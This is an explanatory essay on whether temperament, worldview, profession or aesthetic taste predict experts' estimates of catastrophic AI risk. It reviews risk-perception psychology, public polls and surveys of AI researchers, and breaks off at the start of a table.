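# Do attitudes toward technology predict expert judgements of AI risk?

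## The question and what would count as an answer

Some people who work on artificial intelligence believe it may kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. Others who have read the same arguments think this is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. Many people on both sides have given a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date. People in the field often call it p(doom).

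Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) gathered several of them in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, had put the chance at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put it between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, gave no figure but thought the outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

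Less famous researchers disagree just as much. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group and a group of "skeptics" gave estimates of 25% and 0.1%, respectively.

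Some of this gap comes from people answering different questions. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but studies and individuals word it differently and use different dates. The blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings of p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within ten years, the chance that it does so within two centuries, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds a superintelligence. The date alone can make a large difference. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

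Lohn sees a deeper ambiguity and illustrates it with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, and one has a star while two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least one in six and at most four in six. If you had to bet, you might reasonably go by the faces you have seen and say one in three. All three numbers are sensible answers to "how likely is a star?" In the same way, an expert who says 25% may have solid evidence for and against catastrophe, or may have almost no evidence and be picking a number between the extremes.

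Better wording would probably remove some of the spread. It is hard to see it bringing Yampolskiy and LeCun together.

### Temperament, taste and tribe

Hinton, whom Scribner quotes, said that people who state such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". If so, something besides evidence may be determining the numbers, and several writers think they can identify it. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known version of this argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). Hanson wrote that part of the fear is probably prejudice, since some people recoil from the very idea of a metal mind, and that part is fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. Hanson made a stronger claim in the title of a related blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*.

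The claim to test is that experts' estimates of AI risk reflect their temperament, tastes or social group. This claim combines at least four things that could predict a person's estimate, and they need not occur together.

Disposition toward technology is a person's general tendency to welcome or distrust new technology before judging any particular one. Techno-optimists expect technology in general to do good, while techno-sceptics distrust its promises or effects. Hanson's "fear of change" is one such disposition.

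The recoil from a metal mind is a different kind of attitude, an aesthetic one. An aesthetic attitude is attraction to or repulsion from the look and feel of a technological future, rather than a belief about what will happen. Someone can find a world of humanoid robots hideous and still expect it to be safe. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suspects AI safety researchers of the opposite feeling, an unadmitted pleasure in apocalypse, and points out that their scenarios of doom and of salvation are both lurid, while the one in which nobody builds the AI gets a few dull paragraphs. Hanson thus explains the worry by disgust, while Wennerberg attributes part of its appeal to pleasure. Both could be true of different people. But a theory that explains high risk estimates by either feeling predicts nothing until somebody measures the feelings.

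Profession is easier to record than attitudes toward technology, but it is harder to interpret because it combines several possible influences. People who train AI models for a living may differ from others in their education, colleagues, income and what they have seen the models do.

Another factor is group identity, the sense of belonging to a camp. The essay *Some reasons to not say doomer* describes how this could work: people's beliefs resemble those of the people around them, so AI pessimists and optimists form clusters, and a label such as "doomer" makes a conclusion drawn from evidence part of someone's identity. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* likewise describes a clash of worldviews. Risk researchers use questionnaires to measure something related, cultural worldview, which is a person's preferences about how society should be ordered (individualist or egalitarian, for example).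 Party politics may be a poor substitute for this measure here. Justen notes that Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, took the same side on an AI bill.

A simpler rival explanation is that people give different risk estimates because they have different forecasts about AI. One person expects machines to outperform every human expert within five years and doubts that anyone will be able to control them. Another expects slow progress, with plenty of time to fix what goes wrong. We would expect their risk estimates to differ widely, whatever either of them feels about robots.

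Researchers who take this view look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's risk estimate. A crux's "value of discrimination" is how much its answer is expected to shrink or widen the gap between two people's estimates. A question scores low on this measure if its answer would move both estimates by the same amount in the same direction, even if both changes are large. One way to find cruxes is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would move them. This method has a mixed record in other fields.

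Both explanations can be true at once. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) interprets differing views of AI's future, including experts' views, partly as a competition between "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared pictures of what AI is and what it means for society. Such a picture would presumably shape a person's forecasts, which would then produce their risk estimate.

### Two meanings of "sceptic"

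Here, people concerned about AI risk are those who give a high risk estimate, and people sceptical about it are those who give a very low one. Neither phrase refers to attitudes toward technology in general. This matters because everyday usage suggests a single scale, running from people who favour technology to people who fear AI. News guides to the debate often present it that way. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) puts warring camps on either side of "a cautious middle". McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejects the picture of two opposing sides, and a table with only two questions is enough to show why.

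| | Expects very powerful AI | Does not expect it, at least from present methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes technology** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei | Yann LeCun |
| **Distrusts technology, or the industry behind it** | Bernie Sanders | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, Paris Marx |

Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. A reader who replied to Hanson's blog post named him among people who "very much welcome new technologies in general" but fear superhuman AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If distrust of technology produced high estimates of AI risk, very few people who welcome new technology should give such estimates.

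The diagonally opposite cell contains technology critics who regard talk of extinction as advertising. In KQED's summary, the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna argue that AI's boosters and doomers are "flip sides of the same coin". Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more capable than they are and draws attention away from ordinary harms. Lennard (2026) similarly argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk conveniently lets them avoid discussing data centres and weapons.

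Critics of the industry disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat. Senator Sanders, a longtime critic of large corporations, hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated the panel as part of a "descent into doomerism".

(The placings are rough. Bender and Hanna distrust an industry and its claims, which is not the same as distrusting machines. LeCun now runs an AI laboratory and does expect very capable machines eventually; the disagreement is over whether today's language models lead there.)

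LeCun and Bender both dismiss the danger, but they would give opposite answers to almost any question about whether the technology industry does good. A study that pools them as "sceptics" could easily find no relation between attitudes toward technology and risk estimates even where one exists. For example, distrust of technology might raise the estimates of people who expect very powerful AI, but make people who don't expect it more likely to dismiss the whole subject as hype. The two effects would then cancel out in the average.

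A person's cell in the table also doesn't determine their estimate of AI risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, is extremely enthusiastic about AI and calls Amodei's warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Someone may expect very powerful AI and also expect it to stay under control, but the table's two columns don't include that second forecast.

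### What it means to predict an estimate

In the weakest sense, a trait predicts risk estimates if knowing the trait helps you guess the estimate. The usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the trait and the estimate have no straight-line relation. A related measure, explained variance, is the share of the spread in answers that a predictor such as profession accounts for. Newspapers that compare one group's typical answer with another's don't report explained variance, which can be small even when the groups look very different.

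In an invented example, two professions are equally large, but the median estimate is 3% in one and 0.4% in the other, a more than sevenfold difference. The lower figure is close to the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 that superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. How much of the spread in estimates does profession explain?

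Percentages are awkward for this because small estimates bunch up near zero. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On that scale 3% becomes −3.48 and 0.4% becomes −5.52, so the professions are 2.04 apart. We can assume opinions within each profession follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the same scale.

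- Each profession's average lies 1.02 from the overall average. The variance between professions is 1.02 squared, or about 1.04.
- The variance within each profession is 2 squared, or 4.
- The total is 5.04, and profession explains 1.04/5.04 of it, about 21%.

The other 79% of the variation is disagreement among people in the same profession. About two thirds of the more worried profession give answers between 0.4% and 19%, while about two thirds of the less worried profession give answers between 0.05% and 3%. If you picked one person at random from each, the member of the less worried profession would give the higher number nearly one time in four. Knowing someone's profession would reduce the typical error of your guess by only about a tenth, from 2.25 to 2.

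Explained variance also depends on who is in the sample. If one of the two professions made up 90% of the sample and opinions within each stayed the same, the share of variance explained by profession would fall from 21% to about 9%. If the groups stayed equal in size but colleagues agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 1 within each profession, the share would rise from 21% to 51%. Vague questions lower explained variance for every predictor, because no trait can explain the variation that comes from people interpreting "doom" differently.

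Selection on the outcome, which means recruiting people because of the view under study, causes a much worse distortion. Suppose a researcher invites from these two professions only people whose estimate is above 10% or below 0.1%. Profession now explains about 48% of the variance among those invited, because the researcher has left out the middle, where the professions overlap most. We cannot work out from such a sample alone how well profession predicts opinion among experts at large. The same problem applies to the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites. The gap is real among the people in that study, but the organisers chose them for the two groups because they disagreed.

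Relying on volunteers can cause a milder version of the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general.

Even a real correlation between a trait and a risk estimate doesn't show what causes what. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both. If engineers like technology more than lawyers do and also give lower estimates, the reason might be their liking for technology, or it might be something they know about how the systems fail. Reverse causation occurs when the estimate produces the trait. Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, partly out of fear that AI could kill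 everyone. If a later survey found Tsimerman among worried safety researchers, it would be wrong to conclude from the correlation that the job had caused the worry. Attitudes toward technology may change in the same way, since someone who has come to dread AI might start answering questions about technology in general more negatively.

To settle the matter, a study would therefore need to draw experts at random, ask them about technology in general before anyone mentioned AI (preferably years before), then ask for their forecasts of AI, and then for a risk estimate with the outcome and the date fixed. If techno-optimists and techno-sceptics *with the same forecasts* still gave different estimates, the claim about temperament would be well supported. If the difference disappeared once forecasts were taken into account, the result would be harder to interpret. Temperament might have no influence,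 or it might influence the estimates indirectly, by making some forecasts seem more believable than others. Following the same experts over time would help, since a forecast should change when events contradict it, while temperament need not.

### Causes of a belief and reasons for it

Even if a study found that temperament explains most of the variation in experts' estimates of AI risk, that would not by itself show that any estimate is wrong. An expert who is wary of technology by temperament may still be right about the risk, and the way to find out is to examine the evidence about AI.

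Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is unusually frank about a psychological cause of his lack of concern about AI. He had long worried about climate change instead, and admits that he actively avoided thinking about extinction. He feared that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of death by AI within five years, he would have moral duties he preferred not to face. This fear had nothing to do with AI itself, but it did not make his lack of concern mistaken. He eventually read the arguments, found that the old objections already had standard replies, and remained too uncertain to recommend a position.

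Anyone can also explain an opponent's estimate by pointing to a motive. eNCA reports that accelerationists, who want AI built faster, accuse people who warn of catastrophe of serving companies that hope to crush their rivals through regulation. It also notes that the accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success. If a motive were enough to refute an estimate, both sides would be wrong, but they can't both be wrong when one says that a catastrophe is likely and the other says that it is not.

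The finding would affect how much an outsider should rely on an expert's risk estimate when it is given without the reasoning behind it. If experts' estimates mostly reflect how they felt about technology before they heard of AI risk, a poll of those estimates provides little information about AI, and adding more experts with the same temperament barely helps. The finding would not make the experts' arguments any better or worse.

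## Studies that measured attitudes to technology directly

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how dangerous they find things like nuclear power and food additives, and tried to predict the answers from respondents' characteristics. This work is still the best guide to how much measured temperament and values can explain, although most of it is not about AI catastrophe. It usually finds that they explain some of the differences in people's answers, but not much.

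### Cultural worldview

The cultural theory of risk, one of the best-known theories, comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982) by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It holds that people worry about the dangers that fit their view of how society should work. Egalitarians want power and wealth spread more evenly and already suspect big business, so they readily believe that its products are poisoning people. Individualists want everyone free to compete and trade, and are slower to believe an alarm about pollution because they expect it to end in regulation. Hierarchists think people should defer to legitimate authority, and tend to trust officials who call a technology safe. Fatalists feel they control little in their lives. Researchers measure these worldviews by asking people how far they agree with statements about society.

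*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people's worldviews affect how they interpret new information. Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, was a suitable topic because few members of the public knew anything about it. Polls had found that the few who claimed some knowledge were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and many commentators inferred that everyone else would come to view it more favourably as they learned more. The study tested this inference with about 1,850 people. Some judged nanotechnology without being given any information, while others first read a balanced account of its risks and benefits.

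After receiving the balanced account, people with individualist and hierarchical values were more inclined to see mostly benefits than similar people who had received no information, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values (in this scheme, communitarian is the opposite of individualist) were more inclined to see mostly risks. People with individualist and hierarchical values were also more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology and to approve of it. The researchers concluded that a liking for technology had probably produced both, so the link between them was not good evidence that knowledge leads to approval.

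This makes it less surprising that experts can read the same arguments about AI and still disagree. But the participants were laypeople meeting a subject for more or less the first time. Someone who has trained AI models for a decade has far more evidence to go on, which ought to leave less room for values to fill the gaps. (It might also leave more, since a knowledgeable person can find a flaw in almost any argument they dislike.)

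*Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, a meta-analysis of 67 results from 15,660 people, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Perceived environmental risk had a correlation of 0.25 with egalitarianism, −0.18 with hierarchism, −0.17 with individualism and practically zero with fatalism. Squaring these correlations shows that egalitarianism accounted for about 6% of the variance in perceived risk, and hierarchism and individualism for about 3% each.

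If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of the more egalitarian half of a population will also be in the more worried half, compared with 50% if egalitarianism and worry were unrelated. The difference is real, but it is a weak guide to what a particular person thinks.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought supporters of cultural theory made too much of correlations like these. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) compared worldviews, political attitudes, trust and feelings as predictors of 36 concerns about society and 51 ratings of risk. Trust, another popular explanation of why people fear technologies, accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the risk ratings, and the standard worldview questionnaire accounted for similarly little. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong" as an account of perceived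 risk.

The meta-analysis and Sjöberg report similar numbers but differ on whether a predictor that explains a few per cent of the variance is enough to justify a theory. For the question of AI risk, the small size of the effect matters more than whether the theory holds up, because a trait that explains 6% of the variance leaves 94% unexplained.

The correlations may be small partly because the questionnaires are poor, which Sjöberg also complained about. If people answer the worldview questions partly at random, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose the worldview scale and the risk scale each had a reliability of 0.6. The true correlation behind an observed 0.25 would then be 0.25/0.6, or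 about 0.42, and explained variance would rise from 6% to 17%, a worthwhile gain. But when Johnson and Swedlow (2020) compared the scales derived from Douglas and Wildavsky with Kahan's, in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, neither set was consistently better at predicting judgements in the direction its theory expects. The Douglas and Wildavsky scales did explain more of the variance in perceived risk after controlling for age, sex and similar characteristics.

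### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

A person's feelings about a particular technology are more specific than their worldview, and they predict perceived risk better. In Sjöberg's own survey, such feelings correlated well with the risk ratings, and Sjöberg's review *Risk Perception* (1998) concluded that attitudes and moral values play a crucial part.

Psychologists call a quick good-or-bad feeling "affect". The affect heuristic is the habit of consulting that feeling to answer a harder question, such as how dangerous something is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* to explain why the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together somewhat, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But if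 people judge both from the same feeling, a technology they like will seem both more beneficial and less risky.

Another possible explanation for the inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings was that people carefully subtract the risks from the benefits and report the balance, whichever question they are asked. To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students to rate 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, once for risk and once for benefit. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds per rating before the computer began beeping. Careful subtraction takes time, so time pressure should weaken the relationship if subtraction causes it and strengthen it if feeling does.

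The negative correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was stronger under a time limit. Calculated across students for each item and averaged over the 23 items, it was −0.37 with the limit and −0.12 without it. The change was largest for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation went from 0.07 without the limit to −0.71 with it. For mobile phones, the correlation moved slightly in the opposite direction. Another analysis calculated the correlation across items for each student. There the difference was smaller (−0.45 with the limit and −0.33 without it) and fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance, even on a one-sided test.

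Neither group of students is much evidence of how far experts rely on feeling after years of thinking and arguing about AI. Even the unhurried students took an average of only about five and a half seconds per item.

The same paper describes a further experiment in which people were given favourable or unfavourable information about a technology, such as nuclear power. Telling people that the risks were high made them rate the benefits lower, and telling them that the benefits were high made them rate the risks lower. The original correlation was strong (−0.74) but very imprecise, with a plausible range from −0.92 to −0.30. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated the original result, with a strong negative relation between perceived risks and benefits across three technologies.

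These experiments support half of what Robin Hanson suspects about fear of AI, namely that feelings about machines can affect judgements of their danger. They also show how causation could run the other way in a survey of experts. If hearing that a technology is risky makes people think less of its benefits, an expert who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous will probably come to like it less.

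### Nuclear scientists and toxicologists

Laypeople may judge a hazard by their values or feelings because they have nothing better to go on. Experts have less reason to do this, and several surveys have examined whether they do it too.

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste management than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Perceived risk also varied with the type of institution where a scientist worked.

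The reported differences between fields are statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce differences this large less than 5% of the time. Statistically significant differences can still be small. In a sample of 1,011, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant at this level but would explain only 0.4% of the variance.

Even a large difference between biologists and engineers could have more than one explanation. Each group may be giving proper weight to the part of the problem it understands, since biologists know what radiation does to living tissue and engineers know how a storage cask is built and what it would take to break one. Or people who distrust heavy industry may be more likely to become biologists. A survey of scientists who chose their fields long ago can't separate these explanations.

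The surveys of toxicologists are more revealing because they covered the science as well as the danger. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the main American society of toxicologists and found differences between those working in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic and colleagues, 1995) repeated and extended the survey in Canada. Laypeople put great confidence in an animal study that found a chemical caused cancer, but many toxicologists did not think they could infer much from such a result about the risk to humans. The toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, gender and worldview.

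How well studies in mice predict effects in humans is a question of fact. If toxicologists' worldviews are related to how they answer it, worldview may affect their judgements of a chemical through that answer. Suppose a statistician compared toxicologists with *the same* opinion of animal studies and found that worldview made no further difference to how dangerous they thought chemicals were. Worldview could still have mattered by influencing their opinion of animal studies.

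AI experts also have no settled answer to the technical question of whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well outside them. An expert's view on this can greatly change their risk estimate.

The nuclear debate may be a poor model for AI in another respect. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued that certain elite groups' growing worry about new technologies was partly a substitute for criticising American society. Somebody who disliked big business and big government could object to nuclear reactors because businesses owned them and the government regulated them. Distrust of the nuclear industry therefore went with a high estimate of the danger, whereas distrust of the AI industry often goes with a low estimate of extinction risk, as it does for Emily Bender. A scale of distrust in industry that predicted fear of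 reactors quite well might predict fear of AI extinction badly, or even correlate negatively with it.

### Attitudes to AI

Worldviews seem to matter for attitudes to using AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. They asked about six applications of AI that matter for public policy. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-scepticism were all important drivers of attitudes.

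They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several connected equations at once. This allows a trait like techno-scepticism to affect an attitude both directly and through an intermediate belief, such as how much benefit the person expects. Expected benefit did drive attitudes toward using AI. The method suits the problem of the toxicologists and the mice because the researcher doesn't have to choose between values and beliefs. However, the researcher still has to decide which variables influence which, and answers collected on a single occasion can't confirm that the trait came first.

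Techno-scepticism is a view of technology in general, so it is about as close as these studies come to the disposition that Hanson describes. But it predicted attitudes toward adopting and governing particular applications. A person can want tight rules on AI in a public service because it might treat people unfairly, without thinking that it will exterminate them.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest picture of how experts' general attitudes differ from everyone else's. For the Pew Research Center, they surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, whose subjects ranged from technical research to business, policy and ethics. The experts were much keener on AI:

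| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Feel more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |

Experts' greater knowledge is the natural explanation, but Kahan's experiment is a reason to treat it with caution. People who already like a technology are more likely to learn about it, and few people build a career on something they strongly dislike. Experts also have a financial reason to expect AI to benefit them personally, since their salaries come from working on it.

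Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gender gap was smaller in percentage points among the public, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect.

We can compare the 27-point gap between male and female experts with the worldview studies by converting it to explained variance. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the experts were women. Gender then has a correlation of roughly 0.24 with a yes-or-no answer to whether the effect will be positive, and explains only about 6% of the variance in that answer. Egalitarianism explained almost exactly the same share in the meta-analysis. Among the public, gender explains about 2%.

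The gap may also reflect differences in what the men and women in the sample worked on, rather than in temperament. A conference on ethics and a conference on chip design attract different people, and a researcher who studies biased hiring software may well be less optimistic than one who makes the software run faster. The women were far more worried than the men about bias and the misuse of data but no more worried about job losses, which suggests that the gap isn't just general pessimism.

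Experts' answers also differed by employer. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of experts who worked for companies. When only these two groups are compared, employer explains less than 5% of the variance in the answer. University experts were also slightly less confident in the government's ability to regulate AI (56% had little or no confidence, against 48% of company experts). Their distrust was greatest towards companies, which employed the other group, so it is hard to know whether the difference reflects academics' suspicion of companies or company staff's loyalty to their employers.

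None of these answers is a risk estimate. An expert who expects AI to have a good effect on the country over 20 years can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Pew would count this expert as an optimist, although a newspaper might call them a doomer. Pew's figures also describe only the experts who answered, since nobody has a list of all AI experts to check them against.

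### Helpful chatbots and the end of the world

Favourable opinions of AI products and fear of AI catastrophe are both common among the public. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Fifty-eight per cent had used a chatbot, and 85% of those had found chatbots helpful. Of all respondents, 53% thought it "very" or "somewhat" likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point.

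The published results don't show how many people both find chatbots helpful and expect AI to kill them. About 49% of respondents had used chatbots and found them helpful, and 53% expected AI to kill them. Since these figures add up to 102%, the overlap could be anywhere from about 2% of adults, which is less than the poll's margin of error, to 49%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 26%. The published tables break the answers down by characteristics such as age, sex and party, but not by whether a person likes chatbots.

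Sixty per cent of respondents thought AI would probably become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must have held both views, combining high hopes for the technology with a high estimate of its danger.

It is unclear how seriously to take the 53%, because some answers in the same poll seem inconsistent. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24% must have agreed with both, which is hard to make sense of. Stranger still, only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Some respondents evidently thought that AI would probably destroy humanity but that its effect would be mixed, or were unsure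 what its effect would be.

Many people probably ticked "somewhat likely" for any prediction that sounded possible. The predictions had no dates, and the published results show no one as unsure about them, although respondents could say they were unsure on many other questions in the poll. Wording also affects what AI researchers say about extinction, but few of them would answer this loosely.

A poll about worry produces a lower number. YouGov found 41% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry it was 43%. If a fondness for technology made people dismiss the danger, and if technology workers are fonder of it than most, their figure should have been lower. (More of them, 51% against 45%, did say they were unconcerned, so what really set them apart was that fewer were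 undecided.)

People who like AI more do tend to expect better things from it when the questions are vaguer. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative. The share rose to 62% among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Either using AI reassures people or people who dread it avoid it, and we can't tell which from a single poll. General hopes and fears about AI seem to follow people's experience of it fairly closely, while belief in outright destruction seems to follow it less closely, or at least less reliably.

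We lack a study that measures both attitudes toward technology and judgements of catastrophic AI risk in the same people. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-scepticism, but their outcome measures covered nothing close to catastrophe. The Yahoo/YouGov poll included a question about catastrophe but no scale of attitudes toward technology.

### Taste

Aesthetic attitudes are harder to measure than opinions about chatbots. Research on affect comes close. Finucane and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Zajonc on how feelings accompany perception: "We see a handsome house, an ugly house, or a pretentious house". But they had students rate risk and benefit, and didn't ask whether the students found technologies such as nuclear power stations beautiful. Pew's question about excitement and concern doesn't separate aesthetic attitudes from other reasons for concern either. An expert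 may be concerned about AI because they find the thought of it repulsive, or because of a calculation about computer security.

None of the studies described here measured AI experts' aesthetic attitudes directly. For the public, a rough substitute is the Yahoo/YouGov poll data on which uses of chatbots people find acceptable. Eighty-three per cent called a romantic relationship with a chatbot unacceptable, and 78% said the same of a deep emotional bond. Some of this must be moral disapproval or worry about lonely people, but some is very likely plain distaste.

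If so, distaste is a poor predictor of who expects catastrophe, because a feeling that nearly everybody has can't explain much of the disagreement. At least 30% of respondents must have rejected romance with a chatbot without thinking that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Opinion was more evenly divided on a milder case, a necklace containing a chatbot companion that answers its wearer's questions by text message. Fifty-five per cent of women and 39% of men found it unacceptable, a difference of 16 points. Fifty per cent of women and 45% of men thought AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, a difference barely larger than chance would produce in a poll of this size. These are group averages, so they don't rule out a strong link among individuals between disliking the necklace and being pessimistic about AI.

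Researchers could run a proper test on experts without much difficulty. They could show experts pictures or short descriptions of futures with varying amounts of visible technology, tell them to assume that every future is safe, and ask how attractive they find each one. The experts would give their risk estimates on another occasion. The instruction to assume safety matters most, because otherwise experts who expect robots to kill people could rate a city full of robots as unattractive because of the danger, whatever their attitude to technology.

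## Surveys of AI researchers by field, region and employer

Several teams have asked AI researchers about catastrophe and collected data on their profession and background, which are much easier to record than taste. Researchers have disagreed about the danger for a long time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by machines called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

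### Theorists and engineers

In their own survey, which they ran in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical human will exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In a separate question they gave the year by which such a machine had an even chance of existing. The 170 replies came from four groups:

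| Group | Replies | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Extremely good (mean) | Even chance of the machine by (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 17% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 28% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 6% | 31% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 20% | 2050 |

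Müller and Bostrom called the people from the conferences "theoretical" and the other two groups "technical". Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes this split differently, and gives about 20% for the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields and about 7% for normal technical research.

Only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 gave computer science. The group with the highest estimate, from the conferences on general intelligence, consisted almost entirely of people who did technical work, so the results don't show that philosophers fear AI and engineers don't. Members of this group differed from other engineers in believing that the field should aim directly at a machine with general abilities.

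They don't seem to have disliked the idea, either. They gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, and considered the good extreme more likely than the bad one. They also expected the machine about ten years sooner. Their median estimate of the chance that something far beyond human ability would follow within 30 years was 90%, compared with 50% to 60% in the other groups. These results fit the idea that forecasts drive risk estimates.

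The philosophy conference fits it less well. Its participants gave roughly the same dates as the Greek and most-cited researchers, and many were critical of grand claims about progress in AI, yet their estimate of catastrophe was more than twice as high. Perhaps they had thought harder about how such a machine might go wrong or were warier people, but the survey didn't measure either.

Müller and Bostrom's paper doesn't give the spread of answers within each group. If that spread was about 23 percentage points, as it was for a similar question in 2023, group membership would explain about 9% of the variance in answers.

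Estimates of AI risk vary widely even among people who work in AI safety and governance, although working in the field ought to be a much stronger predictor than attending a conference. Most of them presumably chose the job because they were worried. In a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, described by Astral Codex Ten, their median estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe was only about 10%, and individual answers ranged a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 100%.

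### Three versions of one question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which produced the 5% median quoted in many newspapers. The team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The 2022 round drew on two of the same conferences and had 738 respondents.

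Each person saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed in the cause or the date.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
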